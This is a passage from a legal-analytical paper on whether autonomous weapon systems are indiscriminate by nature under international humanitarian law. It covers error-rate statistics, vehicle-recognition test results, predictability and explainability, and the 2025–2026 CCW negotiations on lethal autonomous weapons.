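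Schmitt raised a different worry. Weak forces have long disguised their fighters as civilians. If a weapon became indiscriminate by nature whenever such tricks fooled it, he argued, the enemy could get it banned by cheating, and would have a reason to cheat more. This worry is justified only when the disguise makes the weapon hold its fire, because the attacker then loses a target but the weapon has done nothing indiscriminate. A tendency to fire at real civilians because some fighters dress as civilians does count against a weapon. It harms the same people whoever caused the confusion, so a reviewer who knows that the enemy fights out of uniform has to treat this as a normal circumstance.

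The normal-use reading may also ban too much. If the munition bought for street fighting fails the test, its owner may not fire it even at a tank column in the desert, where it would work perfectly. With an old rocket that would be a real loss, because nobody can add a control that stops it flying towards a town. The owner of a software-controlled munition can often easily add a boundary, a time limit or a narrower target profile, so that its normal use no longer includes street fighting. Schmitt and Thurnher call for this kind of limit, and the ICRC wants a treaty to limit the targets, duration, area and situations of use of every autonomous weapon system that the treaty does not ban. A built-in limit is also better evidence than an instruction in a manual, because an inspector can test it.

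Such limits can also fail. A munition that relies on satellite navigation to stay within its boundary may cross it if the enemy feeds it false signals. A boundary that interference can defeat gives little protection to the people just outside it, so a reviewer has to include interference among the expected circumstances.

With that addition, the normal-use reading seems the better one for autonomous weapons. It fits what even the defenders of these weapons say a lawful system must be able to do, and a reviewer can use it to decide where to test the munition. It does not specify how well the munition must perform there, and the writers on both sides are vague on that point. For use in towns, Schmitt and Thurnher require "sufficient" ability to distinguish, Anderson and colleagues ask for "sufficiently reliable" parameters, Wood speaks of systems that are "reliable in their functioning", and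 the ICRC speaks of weapons that users cannot "reliably" direct.

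## What an error rate does and does not show

An error rate is the obvious way to put a number on words like "reliable" and "sufficient", which seem to need one. It can count either misses or wrong selections, and the two need different measures.

### Missing the target and choosing the wrong one

Engineers usually measure aim error by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aiming point inside which half of the rounds land. If the rounds scatter in a bell-shaped pattern centred on the aiming point, the share landing within a distance r is 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²). A bomb with a CEP of 10 metres lands within 20 metres about 94 per cent of the time, and beyond 30 metres only about once in 500 drops. A commander can draw a circle with a 30-metre radius on a map and find out who lives inside it.

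A weapon's circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the target within which half its shots land, can hide rare, large errors. Suppose a guided bomb lands within five metres of its target 95 times in 100, but loses guidance the other five times and lands a kilometre away. Its CEP is still no more than five metres, because it doesn't depend on how far the worst drops miss.

For selection error, the false positive rate matters most to civilians. It is the share of protected people or objects that the system wrongly classifies as targets. The system can also miss real targets. Bo (2025) argues in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that developers have to train and test for both errors but do not always do so. A designer can usually raise the level of confidence the software requires before the weapon fires, which spares more civilians but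 misses more real targets. A low false positive rate therefore does not show that a weapon can identify real targets, since a weapon that never fires would have a rate of zero.

A commander cannot predict a radius within which a selection error will fall, because the weapon may strike anything that resembles its target anywhere in the area it searches. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that looks for utility trucks because enemy soldiers have been using them, and may strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A weapon that listens for a particular type of military submarine is much less likely to strike a merchant ship.

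A weapon that flies accurately to the wrong vehicle may not count as one that "cannot be directed" within the meaning of Article 51(4). In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood argues that a bomb cannot distinguish civilians either, and that the user directs the weapon in both cases.

A bomb does not need to distinguish anything, because the pilot has already chosen where it should go. When the weapon chooses, only its classification connects the commander's wish to destroy troop carriers with the vehicle it destroys. If the classification is poor enough, the commander can direct the weapon at troop carriers no better than the rocket crews near Zagreb could hit the Ministry of Defence. That supports the ICRC's view that the test covers selection as well as aim. But a court can at least try to compare an aiming error with a map, because the error is a distance, as the Gotovina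 trial judges did with their 200-metre margin of error. The consequences of a false positive rate, which is a proportion, depend on who is in the area.

### The same error rate on different roads

Suppose a group of loitering munitions correctly flags 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian ones. The group has enough warheads to strike everything it flags, and it assesses each vehicle once. The table gives the average result for three places.

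| Vehicles in the area | Military vehicles struck | Civilian vehicles struck | Share of strikes that hit civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 military, 1,000 civilian | 9.5 | 10 | about 51% |
| 10 military, 10 civilian | 9.5 | 0.1 | about 1% |
| 10 military, no civilian | 9.5 | 0 | 0% |

The general formula is:

share of strikes that hit civilians = (f × C) / (s × M + f × C)

Here M and C are the numbers of military and civilian vehicles, s is the share of military vehicles that the system recognises, and f is the false positive rate. For the busy road, the formula gives 10 / (9.5 + 10), or about 51 per cent.

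The munitions are identical in all three places. On the busy road, more than half of their strikes hit civilians, which few lawyers would defend, while in the empty area none do. So a false positive rate of 1 per cent does not by itself show whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature. Even on the busy road, the manufacturer could truthfully advertise the system as 99 per cent accurate, because it classifies about 999.5 of the 1,010 vehicles correctly.

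Bo asks whether a 50 per cent error rate would make an autonomous weapon system indiscriminate, or whether it would take 70 per cent, and calls this a complex question. Part of the difficulty is that "error rate" could mean several things. The munitions in the example err on 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, 5 per cent of military vehicles, and 51 per cent of strikes on the busy road.

The ratio of s to f is more informative than either figure alone. Here it is 95, so the system is 95 times as likely to flag a military vehicle as a civilian one. If there are 95 civilian vehicles for every military one, half of the strikes hit civilians. To keep that share to 5 per cent, there can be no more than five civilian vehicles for every military one. A system with a ratio of 1 would be equally likely to flag either kind of vehicle, so it would literally strike them "without distinction". In that case,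 error rates alone come closest to showing that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, but even this system would harm no civilians in an area where none are present.

A tester also has to specify whether the 1 per cent is a share of vehicles or of assessments, because a loitering munition may pass over the same car many times. If it assessed each civilian vehicle ten times and its errors were independent, the chance of flagging a given vehicle would rise from 1 per cent to almost 10 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). On the busy road it would then strike about 96 civilian vehicles, and roughly nine strikes in ten would be wrong.

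The share of strikes that hit civilians also differs from the number of civilians harmed. If there were 1,000 military vehicles on the busy road instead of ten, the share would fall to about 1 per cent, but the munitions would still destroy ten civilian vehicles. The share is better evidence of whether a user can direct the weapon at military objectives, while the number matters for proportionality.

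Lawyers disagree even about the road with ten vehicles of each kind, where the munitions have roughly a one in ten chance of striking at least one civilian vehicle. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected" to trigger strikes, but it does not specify whether a one in ten chance is enough. Wood discusses anti-tank weapons that search for the sound or vibration of a heavy vehicle and may therefore hit construction or farm machinery. He thinks an army may sometimes use them near such machinery if destroying the enemy's armour is critical, no available weapon is more discriminate and the risk to civilians is not excessive.

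On either view, the verdict depends on the mix of vehicles the weapon will encounter. On the normal-use reading, a reviewer can estimate that mix from where the army expects to use its munitions, such as a front line that civilians have mostly left, and put it into the formula. On the any-lawful-use reading, the reviewer may assume there is no civilian traffic and set C to zero, so a weapon passes whatever its false positive rate.

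### Faults that every copy shares

An average error rate of 1 per cent also does not show whether the errors occur together. Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes, each with a 1 per cent chance of hitting the wrong target. If the errors are independent, like separate rolls of a die, there will be about 10 wrong strikes, with a standard deviation of about 3 (√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99)). Fewer than two such campaigns in 1,000 would have more than 20 wrong strikes.

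Now suppose that every munition runs the same software, and that there is a 1 per cent chance that conditions in this campaign will expose a fault that sends every strike to the wrong target. The average number of mistakes is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 100, because there is a 99 per cent chance of no mistakes and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000.

Real systems will fall somewhere between these extremes, but even small correlations between errors matter a great deal. If n is the number of strikes, p is the chance of error in each and ρ is the correlation between errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if all copies fail together), the standard deviation of the number of errors is √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)). A correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation in this example from about 3 to about 10.

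Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, found a fault of this kind in software that recognises vehicles in radar images. Shaya trained a neural network on images of 40 models of civilian vehicle in two simple landscapes, sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on images from a factory area, a town and a wood. The network named the correct model in 96.8 per cent of fresh images from the landscapes it had trained on, but in only 22.8 per cent of images from the new places. Guessing would have scored 2.5 per cent.

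Shaya then blanked out the vehicles. The network still identified the correct model 75.6 per cent of the time in the training landscapes, so it must have learned to associate each model with the ground around it. This association lowered its accuracy in the new places, where blanking out the background instead of the vehicles raised the score from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent. Every copy of that network would rely on the background in the same way. A second network, which its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more in the standard tests. So even if an army bought software from two suppliers, both could fail together.

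The test does not measure civilian harm. Confusing one make of civilian lorry with another would not cause a weapon to strike either of them, so the 22.8 per cent figure does not give a false positive rate. The relevant finding for weapons is that the network performed very well until the surroundings changed, then failed broadly.

People can share errors too, since one bad briefing can convince a whole company of soldiers that a convoy is hostile. An opinion writer for Common Dreams (2021) compared the difference between human and algorithmic error to the difference between mailing a letter and tweeting, because a single algorithm may control many weapons at once. This is probably right about scale, but the difference is one of degree. A company that acts on a bad briefing may also include a soldier who notices the children in the convoy and stops firing, whereas copies of the same program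 give the same output when they receive the same images.

A shared fault might fall under the clause of Article 51(4) on weapons whose effects "cannot be limited". The argument against this is that the clause suits things like disease, which spread from where they start, whereas each munition in the example has a small warhead that damages only what it hits. On that view, the harm comes from 1,000 bad selections, which the clause on aim already covers. But the ICRC understands the clause to include effects that users cannot control in time or space, and 1,000 wrong strikes across a country in one night would look much like that to the people living there.

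An army's ability to limit the harm depends largely on how it launches the munitions. If it sends 20 at a time and checks what they hit before sending more, a shared fault will cause about 20 wrong strikes before somebody notices. If it launches all 1,000 together and cannot recall them, it will discover the fault too late to stop any of them, even though the software and the average error rate are the same. Checking is less useful against independent errors, because one wrong strike does not help predict the next. It also requires somebody to see what the munitions have hit, which may take days if they are striking far behind enemy lines.

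The rule on proportionality does not deal clearly with the difference between independent and shared errors. It concerns the civilian harm the attacker should expect, and the average is ten wrong strikes in both cases. A commander who looked only at the average would treat a near certainty of about ten mistakes and a small chance of 1,000 as the same risk.

### What to compare the machine with

Even a well-measured error rate is high or low only by comparison. The strictest standard, a weapon that makes no errors, would rule out every rifle as well. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher whom Bo quotes, asks for less. He would still object to an army that claims its systems are right 99.9 per cent of the time but cannot explain how they apply the law in the remaining cases.

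Wood prefers to compare the machine with another available weapon, such as the drone with the bomb at the command centre. He allows an exception to the duty to choose the less harmful weapon when the army needs to keep the drone for a different mission. But that duty applies to a person choosing between weapons for a particular attack, and it does not determine whether either weapon is indiscriminate by nature. If a weapon only had to be better than the alternative, its lawfulness would depend on what else the army owned. The appeal judges in the Martić case dismissed as irrelevant the argument about whether the Krajina army had a better rocket.

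Without the machine, there might also have been no attack at all. For example, soldiers might make 100 strikes and hit the wrong target 2 per cent of the time, while cheap munitions make 1,000 strikes and hit the wrong target 1 per cent of the time. The munitions would have half the error rate but would hit ten wrong targets instead of two. Commanders already have to consider not attacking, because the proportionality rule can forbid an attack even if every other way of attacking would be worse.

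Most of the public argument, however, compares the machine with a human soldier. The ban on indiscriminate weapons does not mention soldiers, and soldiers do not undergo weapons review, but the law rests on the assumption that fallible people can comply with it. If a machine picks out military objectives as well as a competent soldier would in the same place, it would be strange to say that it cannot be directed at them. Human performance is therefore a plausible guide to what "reliably" should mean, if it can be measured.

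### Machines against soldiers

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics have too much faith in people. Soldiers are overconfident, see what they expect to see, and let fear and anger affect their judgement, and training does little to correct this. Heller expects machines, which lack those weaknesses, to comply with IHL better than people do. He regards recognising a combatant, or even a surrender, as little more than object recognition.

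There is plenty of evidence that people choose targets badly. A survey of cases by CNA (2018), an American research organisation, describes troops who mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, a sniper who mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter, and a helicopter crew that aimed at a convoy carrying women and children. In the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, friendly fire caused 17 per cent of American casualties.

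That last figure is the share of American casualties that Americans caused, not an error rate, so it also depends on how many the Iraqi forces caused. If the Iraqis had fought more effectively, the percentage would have fallen without American troops becoming any more careful. Comparing soldiers with a machine would require knowing how many people and vehicles the soldiers saw, how many were civilian, and how often the soldiers fired at the wrong ones. Bo doubts that a meaningful comparison is possible, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and military secrecy makes them hard to obtain.

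The figures for machines also have problems. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, accuse Heller of comparing real, flawed people with an ideal machine. They traced his figure of 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects to company material. They also traced his claim that a detector identifies weapons with nearly 95 per cent certainty to a company's promotional video for a product that finds concealed guns in places like shopping malls and hotels. Heller and Wood both cite a 2020 article by Elliot Winter on how well machines recognise people and things, so their agreement on that point is weaker evidence than it looks.

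Bo adds that an accuracy rate describes the sample testers used to measure it and may not hold in new circumstances. She also objects to treating a program's output as a judgement, because applying the rules on distinction requires evaluation as well as recognition. This objection is strongest when the target is a person, whose conduct determines whether a soldier may attack them, and much weaker when it is a tank.

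Recent tests support the critics' claims about vehicles in difficult conditions. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO covered photographs of 18 types of military vehicle with increasing amounts of simulated obstruction. One model named 81 per cent of the vehicles correctly when nothing blocked the view. With about 80 per cent of the picture covered, its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points when the obstruction was vertical bars and by 60.2 points when it was rain. The software seems to recognise a vehicle more easily from large visible patches than from the same area broken into specks.

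A better score in clear conditions can be misleading. In one experiment, training part of a model on a few hundred vehicle photographs raised its accuracy on clear images from 55.6 to 88 per cent. But averaged over every level of simulated snow, the model kept 54 per cent of its clear-weather accuracy before the training and only 36 per cent afterwards. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 per cent before and 32 per cent after, so a buyer who looked only at the results for clear images would greatly overestimate the improvement in snow.

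Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight freely available types of detection software on new footage of people and vehicles from France and Norway, some of it in snow. The best scored 29.3 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many objects the software finds with how many of its detections are correct. For small objects seen from the air, roughly the view from a loitering munition, none reached 10 on a stricter version of the measure.

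These scores are a poor guide to what a well-funded army could achieve. Developers had trained the software on civilian images, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military ones is still crucial. Some scores were low because the software's box around a tank left out the gun barrel, which would hardly matter in a weapon. But an armed group with little money could download the same software and attach it to a cheap drone.

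In Shaya's radar tests, more training data did not always improve accuracy. In one test, the network was trained on images of most vehicle models from the test angle, but for the remaining few, the nearest angle in its training data was 45 degrees away. It identified those few correctly only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when it was trained on no models from the test angle. It labelled most of the images it got wrong as models it had been trained on from that angle. If military software behaves the same way, it could label a civilian vehicle that is missing from its library as a tank.

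Poor recognition does not necessarily mean more civilian deaths, because the software may fail by missing targets. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment with synthetic faces, found that blur and low resolution mainly caused the system to miss true matches. Its highest false positive rates were about a twentieth of its highest false negative rates. False matches were most common when images were close to their original quality, though low contrast or too much brightness could also produce many. A weapon that behaved like this would hold its fire in fog and might endanger civilians more in harsh sunlight.

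People, too, may do worse than their average in these conditions. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article about how to certify such systems, attributes many mistaken attacks to time pressure and incomplete information. It still concludes that autonomous weapons cannot yet handle engagements with high uncertainty, which suggests that machines are hardest to trust in the conditions where their help would be most valuable.

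None of the three sets of vehicle tests measured the false positive rate in the base-rate formula, which is how often software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. Shaya's collection of 40 models has only civilian vehicles, van Woerden and colleagues used only military types, and Liezenga and colleagues merged military and civilian vehicles into a single class. To find the rate and compare it with a soldier's, testers would have to show the software and the soldier the same mixed traffic in the same weather and count how often each identified a civilian vehicle as military.

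## Systems whose behaviour cannot be predicted

A false positive rate helps a commander only if it holds where the weapon will be used. The ICRC argues that with some systems nobody can know beforehand whether it will, and that this alone makes the weapon indiscriminate by nature. If that is right, a reviewer could reject such a system without measuring its error rate.

### The ICRC's argument

An autonomous weapon system selects its own targets, so its user can direct it only by knowing what kinds of targets it will select. The ICRC largely assumes this in its position paper and focuses on systems that work in opaque ways. Engineers call these systems black boxes because neither the reviewers who approve the weapon nor the commander who launches it can tell why the input data led to a particular classification. According to the paper, using a system is "tantamount to blind firing" if its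 design leaves users unable to understand, predict or explain its output. Such users cannot direct the weapon at a specific military objective or control its effects, so the weapon is indiscriminate by nature.

The paper extends this to two other kinds of system. Some go on learning after launch, so the way they select targets may change during the attack. Others are swarms, groups of munitions that coordinate with one another and may behave in ways that no single munition's program specifies. Users of a complex swarm would know only the probabilities of what it might do under the conditions they expected it to meet. The ICRC doubts that a commander could foresee the effects well enough and concludes that such systems would "likely" be indiscriminate by nature. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

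The comparison with blind firing is not enough to show that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature. Townley's artillery crew, who fire a shell without aiming it at anything, carry out an indiscriminate attack with a lawful gun, because a crew with a map and an observer could have aimed it. The ICRC has to show that no amount of testing, instruction or restriction would let any user predict the weapon's effects. It seems to recognise this, since it describes a system that "precludes" understanding. An army that buys ordinary recognition software and never tests it cannot predict the effects either, but the fault lies with the army for neglecting its duties of review and precaution, and the software itself might be excellent.

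The three verbs can also be read strictly or leniently. A strict reading would rule out a system if users cannot do one of the three things, while a lenient reading would rule it out only if they can do none of them. The choice matters for the large class of software that people can predict but not explain, which only the strict reading would rule out.

### Predicting without explaining

In September 2026, a representative of Nottingham University told the CCW's expert group that predictability means reliably anticipating what a system will do under foreseeable conditions of use, while explainability means understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under those conditions. This account comes from an automatic transcript of the talks (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

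A weapon's behaviour can be explainable without being predictable, and the reverse is also true. Physics fully explains the path of a bomb hanging from a balloon, and a meteorologist could work out afterwards why it came down on a particular farm, but Townley still counts it among the very few weapons that nobody can direct. A commander can sensibly act on the reports of a scout who has identified enemy tanks correctly for two years, even though the commander, and perhaps the scout, cannot explain how the scout does it. A neural network that has classified 10,000 vehicles in one valley with two mistakes deserves similar trust, at least in that valley and for as long as the traffic stays the same.

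So users do not need an explanation of a weapon's behaviour to direct it, and having one is not enough. The ban depends on whether they can direct the weapon, and for that they need to predict what it will do. An explanation matters when it improves their predictions, and it helps most in conditions the weapon was not tested in. For example, Shaya's radar network did well on familiar landscapes and badly on new ones. By blanking out the vehicles, Shaya found that the network was partly recognising the ground around them. This explanation is crude and did not require tracing the network's inner workings, but an army that had it would know to distrust the network in a wood before sending it to one. An explanation is also useful after a wrong strike, because it can help the army judge whether to expect the same mistake from every other copy.

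The user also has to be able to predict that whatever the system strikes will be a lawful target. The crew of a ship's close-in gun cannot say which missile it will shoot at or when, yet the ICRC does not want to ban such guns. An anti-personnel mine is predictable, since it explodes under anyone who steps on it, but knowing this does not help its user direct it at soldiers.

An attack can be unpredictable even when the software is predictable, because the target's status can change after launch. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers before the weapon strikes it. The system may have matched the bus to its target profile exactly as the commander expected. Explainability would not have helped, though a shorter flight might have. The paper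 therefore proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, which are far more likely to remain lawful targets between launch and strike.

### Why a howitzer passes

Gunners also know only the probability that a shell will land in a given place. If that were enough to make a weapon indiscriminate by nature, the ban would cover all artillery, which no state believes. In Geneva, Turkey's delegate said that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for learning systems, and that nobody could guarantee it for any complex system, including human operators. Pakistan's delegate, who wanted to keep a requirement of predictability in the text, agreed that nobody could achieve it absolutely. Any objection to unpredictable software must therefore depend on the particular probabilities involved,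 since uncertainty alone is not enough.

A howitzer's scatter is much the same on the battlefield as on the test range, once the crew adjusts for conditions. Shaya's network, however, lost most of its accuracy when the landscape changed, and a commander could not have predicted this from its score on familiar ground.

Gunners also know why shells stray. The experts at the Gotovina trial could list the causes and roughly estimate the error from each in metres. A crew that knows the wind has changed can correct for it, or at least expect a wider scatter. But a learned system may err because of something nobody has thought to measure, such as the colour of the soil.

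The largest difference between a gun and a munition that searches for its own targets is how far an error can reach. Suppose half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aiming point (its circular error probable), in the usual bell-shaped pattern. The chance of a shell landing more than 200 metres away is then 0.5^((200/50)²), or 0.5¹⁶, about one in 65,000. That leaves out blunders such as loading the wrong charge, but it lets a commander say who is in danger. A munition that searches an area five kilometres in radius can select the wrong target anywhere inside it. That area is 625 times as large as a circle 200 metres in radius, and a mistake is as likely at its edge as in the middle.

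These problems do not rule out learned systems as a class. An army could confine one to a few square kilometres of open sea for ten minutes, give it a target profile that fits only warships' radars, and test it thoroughly in those waters. Its errors would be about as stable and bounded as a howitzer's, though nobody could explain its individual outputs. A gun's errors can also become less stable and bounded if its barrel is worn and its crew has no weather data. The ICRC's argument is strongest against systems that have no such limits and are used in places unlike those where they were tested. On the normal-use reading, the ban on a weapon as such would apply to these systems only if the army expects to use them in such places.

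### Learning after launch

The argument is stronger for systems that keep learning once they are in the air, because their software changes after the army has tested it. A munition might, for example, update its model of an enemy supply lorry whenever it detects a lorry beside a tank. If civilian lorries queue behind a tank column at a checkpoint, the munition may learn to treat them as targets. Tests from the previous month would be of little help in predicting this, because the change depends on what the munition detects that afternoon.

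Software that adjusts to a dirty lens or a strong crosswind makes a weapon's effects more predictable, while software that rewrites its own target profile makes them less so. The December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS made a similar distinction, under which states should ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Such a limit removes the danger without anyone having to decide whether the whole weapon is indiscriminate by nature. However, the state that builds the weapon decides how much change counts as significant.

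The weak point in the ICRC's account of swarms is its reliance on probabilities, since a table of artillery ranges also gives probabilities for expected conditions. A better reason to worry is that the members interact. Ten munitions have 45 possible pairs and a hundred have 4,950, so a trial with ten may reveal little about how a hundred behave. But interaction affects the swarm's movements as much as its choice of targets. If the members divide up the search area unpredictably, but each strikes only what matches a fixed and narrow profile, a commander can still say what kind of thing will be hit. If they share identifications and act on them, however, one munition's mistake about a bus could become the whole swarm's mistake, and errors that would otherwise be independent would happen together.

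### Two bans in the December 2025 draft

The expert group had been working since 2024 under a mandate to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The Netherlands chaired the group and circulated successive drafts. States could accept these provisionally, but no part was final until the whole text was.

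The CCW GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 dealt with indiscriminate weapons and unpredictable effects in separate clauses. The first prohibits using inherently indiscriminate systems "in all circumstances". The next prohibits using a system if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires "in the circumstances of their use". That last phrase makes the second prohibition depend on the particular attack, so it might rule out using an opaque system over a town but not on the high seas.

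This falls well short of the ICRC's conclusion. States were provisionally willing to say that nobody may use a system whose effects they cannot foresee. They did not say that such a system is indiscriminate by nature, though the first clause leaves room for a state to argue it. The ICRC read a later draft, from July 2026, more generously. That draft added a clause, 39(c), on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC said that this clause and the ban on unforeseeable effects together put into practice the prohibition of both indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks. But paragraph 39, unlike the ban, was not a prohibition, because, as the Swiss delegate noted in September, it said only what states "should" do.

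Article 51(4) requires only that a user be able to limit a weapon's effects, while the draft's ban on unforeseeable effects also requires that the user be able to anticipate them. A small warhead that always strikes somewhere inside a fenced area has limited effects, but its user may have no idea what it will hit there. The natural reading of "cannot be anticipated and limited" is that a weapon is banned if it fails either requirement. A state that wanted a weaker rule could argue that the clause covers only weapons that fail both, and the wording does not quite rule this out.

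### What "anticipated" requires

In the group's final week, delegations argued over whether the word "anticipate" should also appear in the paragraphs on human judgement. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate wanted to keep it because the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. Canada suggested referring to effects that people can "reasonably" anticipate. The United Kingdom tied the word to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to judge the harm they expect and the advantage they anticipate. The ICRC said that IHL requires users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself.

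These delegations agreed on the word more than on its legal effect. Under the rule on proportionality, an attacker is judged by what they should have expected on the information available, so a commander who has no reason to suspect a software fault anticipates no harm from it, and ignorance is something of an excuse. Under a ban on effects that users "cannot" anticipate, a commander who does not know what the system will strike may not launch it, even with no particular reason to expect a mistake. The ICRC's argument about blind firing depends on this second sense, while Singapore and Canada were mostly defending the first.

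Switzerland's delegate argued for the stricter sense by asking how a state can comply with IHL, for instance in assessing collateral damage, if it cannot predict the effects of the system it wants to use. A state could answer that it can cap the damage without predicting the details, by limiting the area and the number of strikes. That answer is good in open country but poor in a town, where even a small area may hold several hundred people whom the system could mistake for fighters.

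### The eve of adoption

On 3 September 2026, the day before the group was due to finish, the chair circulated a revised draft with two notable omissions. One was a clause in the December version under which states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that nobody can use in compliance with IHL, apart from a minimum quantity for training and for developing countermeasures. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, the chair explained that some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" might water down existing obligations. He left the matter for possible future negotiations.

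At least nine delegations, including Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Germany and New Zealand, said they regretted the loss of the clause or were worried by it. They had good reason, since a weapons ban is useful mainly because it can take effect before anyone fires. Without the clause, the draft still forbade the use of an inherently indiscriminate system, but a government could build, store and sell one without breaching the text. In fairness to the chair, the customary rule that the ICRC recorded in 2005 also covers only use.

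The other omission was the word "explainable". Chile recorded its concern that paragraph 39(c) no longer listed explainability alongside reliability, predictability and traceability. Austria, Pakistan and Peru also regretted the change, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, told the meeting that it saw no reason for it. On the analysis above, the omission matters less than it seemed to. Users can direct a weapon if they can reliably predict its behaviour, even if they cannot explain it, and traceable records would let investigators reconstruct what went wrong.

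States also challenged the remaining words. The United States said it would prefer to delete 39(c) altogether, though it was willing to work on the concepts. Israel supported deletion and objected above all to "traceable", because it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to IHL. Turkey wanted to add "adequately" or "reasonably" before "predictable". Pakistan and Ireland were ready to discuss qualifiers as long as the concepts stayed in the text, and Pakistan argued that nobody can hold people accountable for a strike without traceable records. Losing "predictable" would have done far more damage than losing "explainable", because the ability to direct these weapons depends on their being predictable.

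The ban on unforeseeable effects, by then paragraph 32, also met resistance. The United States repeated technical concerns and said that the paragraph overlapped with neighbouring paragraphs. This is partly true, because using a weapon whose effects nobody can limit as IHL requires already breaks IHL. But the overlap is incomplete as long as the word "anticipated" stays in the text. Russia proposed adding a passage from the group's 2019 report, which would be much easier to comply with than a ban. Under that passage, states must consider the risk of civilian casualties and should consider other risks, such as loss of control of the system.

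By contrast, hardly anyone disputed the substance of the ban on inherently indiscriminate systems. The American delegate accepted it and asked only to replace "which" with "that". This concedes less than it seems to, because the Pentagon's definition limits the ban to weapons whose every use would be expected to be illegal. Russia wanted "must not be used" in place of "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use", and called the change stylistic. Norway's delegate thought the two wordings meant more or less the same, but joined Austria, Cuba, Panama, Peru and Switzerland in insisting on a clear prohibition. The chair put paragraphs 32 and 39(c) aside for more work that night.

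The group adopted its report, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari calls it a significant diplomatic breakthrough because states agreed on a set of elements by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes it as "significantly watered down". Both can be true, because 128 governments had to accept the text.

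Sari's analysis of paragraph 25 raises a further problem of prediction. The paragraph defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as any weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and lethally strike a target without a human operator stepping in. Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated, which Sari thinks limited the definition to parts with a meaningful link to the weapon. The chair thought the new wording meant the same. Sari doubts this and describes a network in which different sensors may find the target on different days, so nobody can necessarily say in advance which parts make up the weapon. A commander who doesn't know which parts make up the system will have trouble predicting what it will do, and test results for one combination of parts may not hold for another.

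### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the Seventh Review Conference, the CCW's periodic meeting of all its parties, in Geneva in November. Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 such countries. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots put the number of states in favour of a binding instrument at 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The last two figures measure slightly different things, because a state can favour a binding instrument without accepting the chair's draft as the starting point.

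Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The talks broke down early on 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. That is the Guardian's account, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to the United States as well as Russia. The accounts are compatible, since Russia may have been the last to hold out on a point both governments opposed.

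The conference instead adopted a two-year mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding. It could be a new protocol to the convention or a political declaration that governments may ignore. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The consensus rule still applies, so any of the 128 parties can block a clause on unpredictable systems, as the United States and Russia were in a position to do in September.

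States that want a stricter rule could write a separate treaty, as they did for anti-personnel mines. A treaty on unpredictable weapons would be harder to apply, because an inspector can recognise a mine by sight but would need test data, and probably the software, to decide whether anyone can predict what a munition will strike.

The ICRC had asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027, and during the conference it issued a statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), warning states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. On 3 December its law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which returns to a narrower demand, a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Prediction is hardest for these weapons, because a person can surrender, fall wounded or pick up a rifle between the launch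 and the strike. The July draft had contained no such ban, and in August the ICRC had asked the expert group to add one covering any system triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact.

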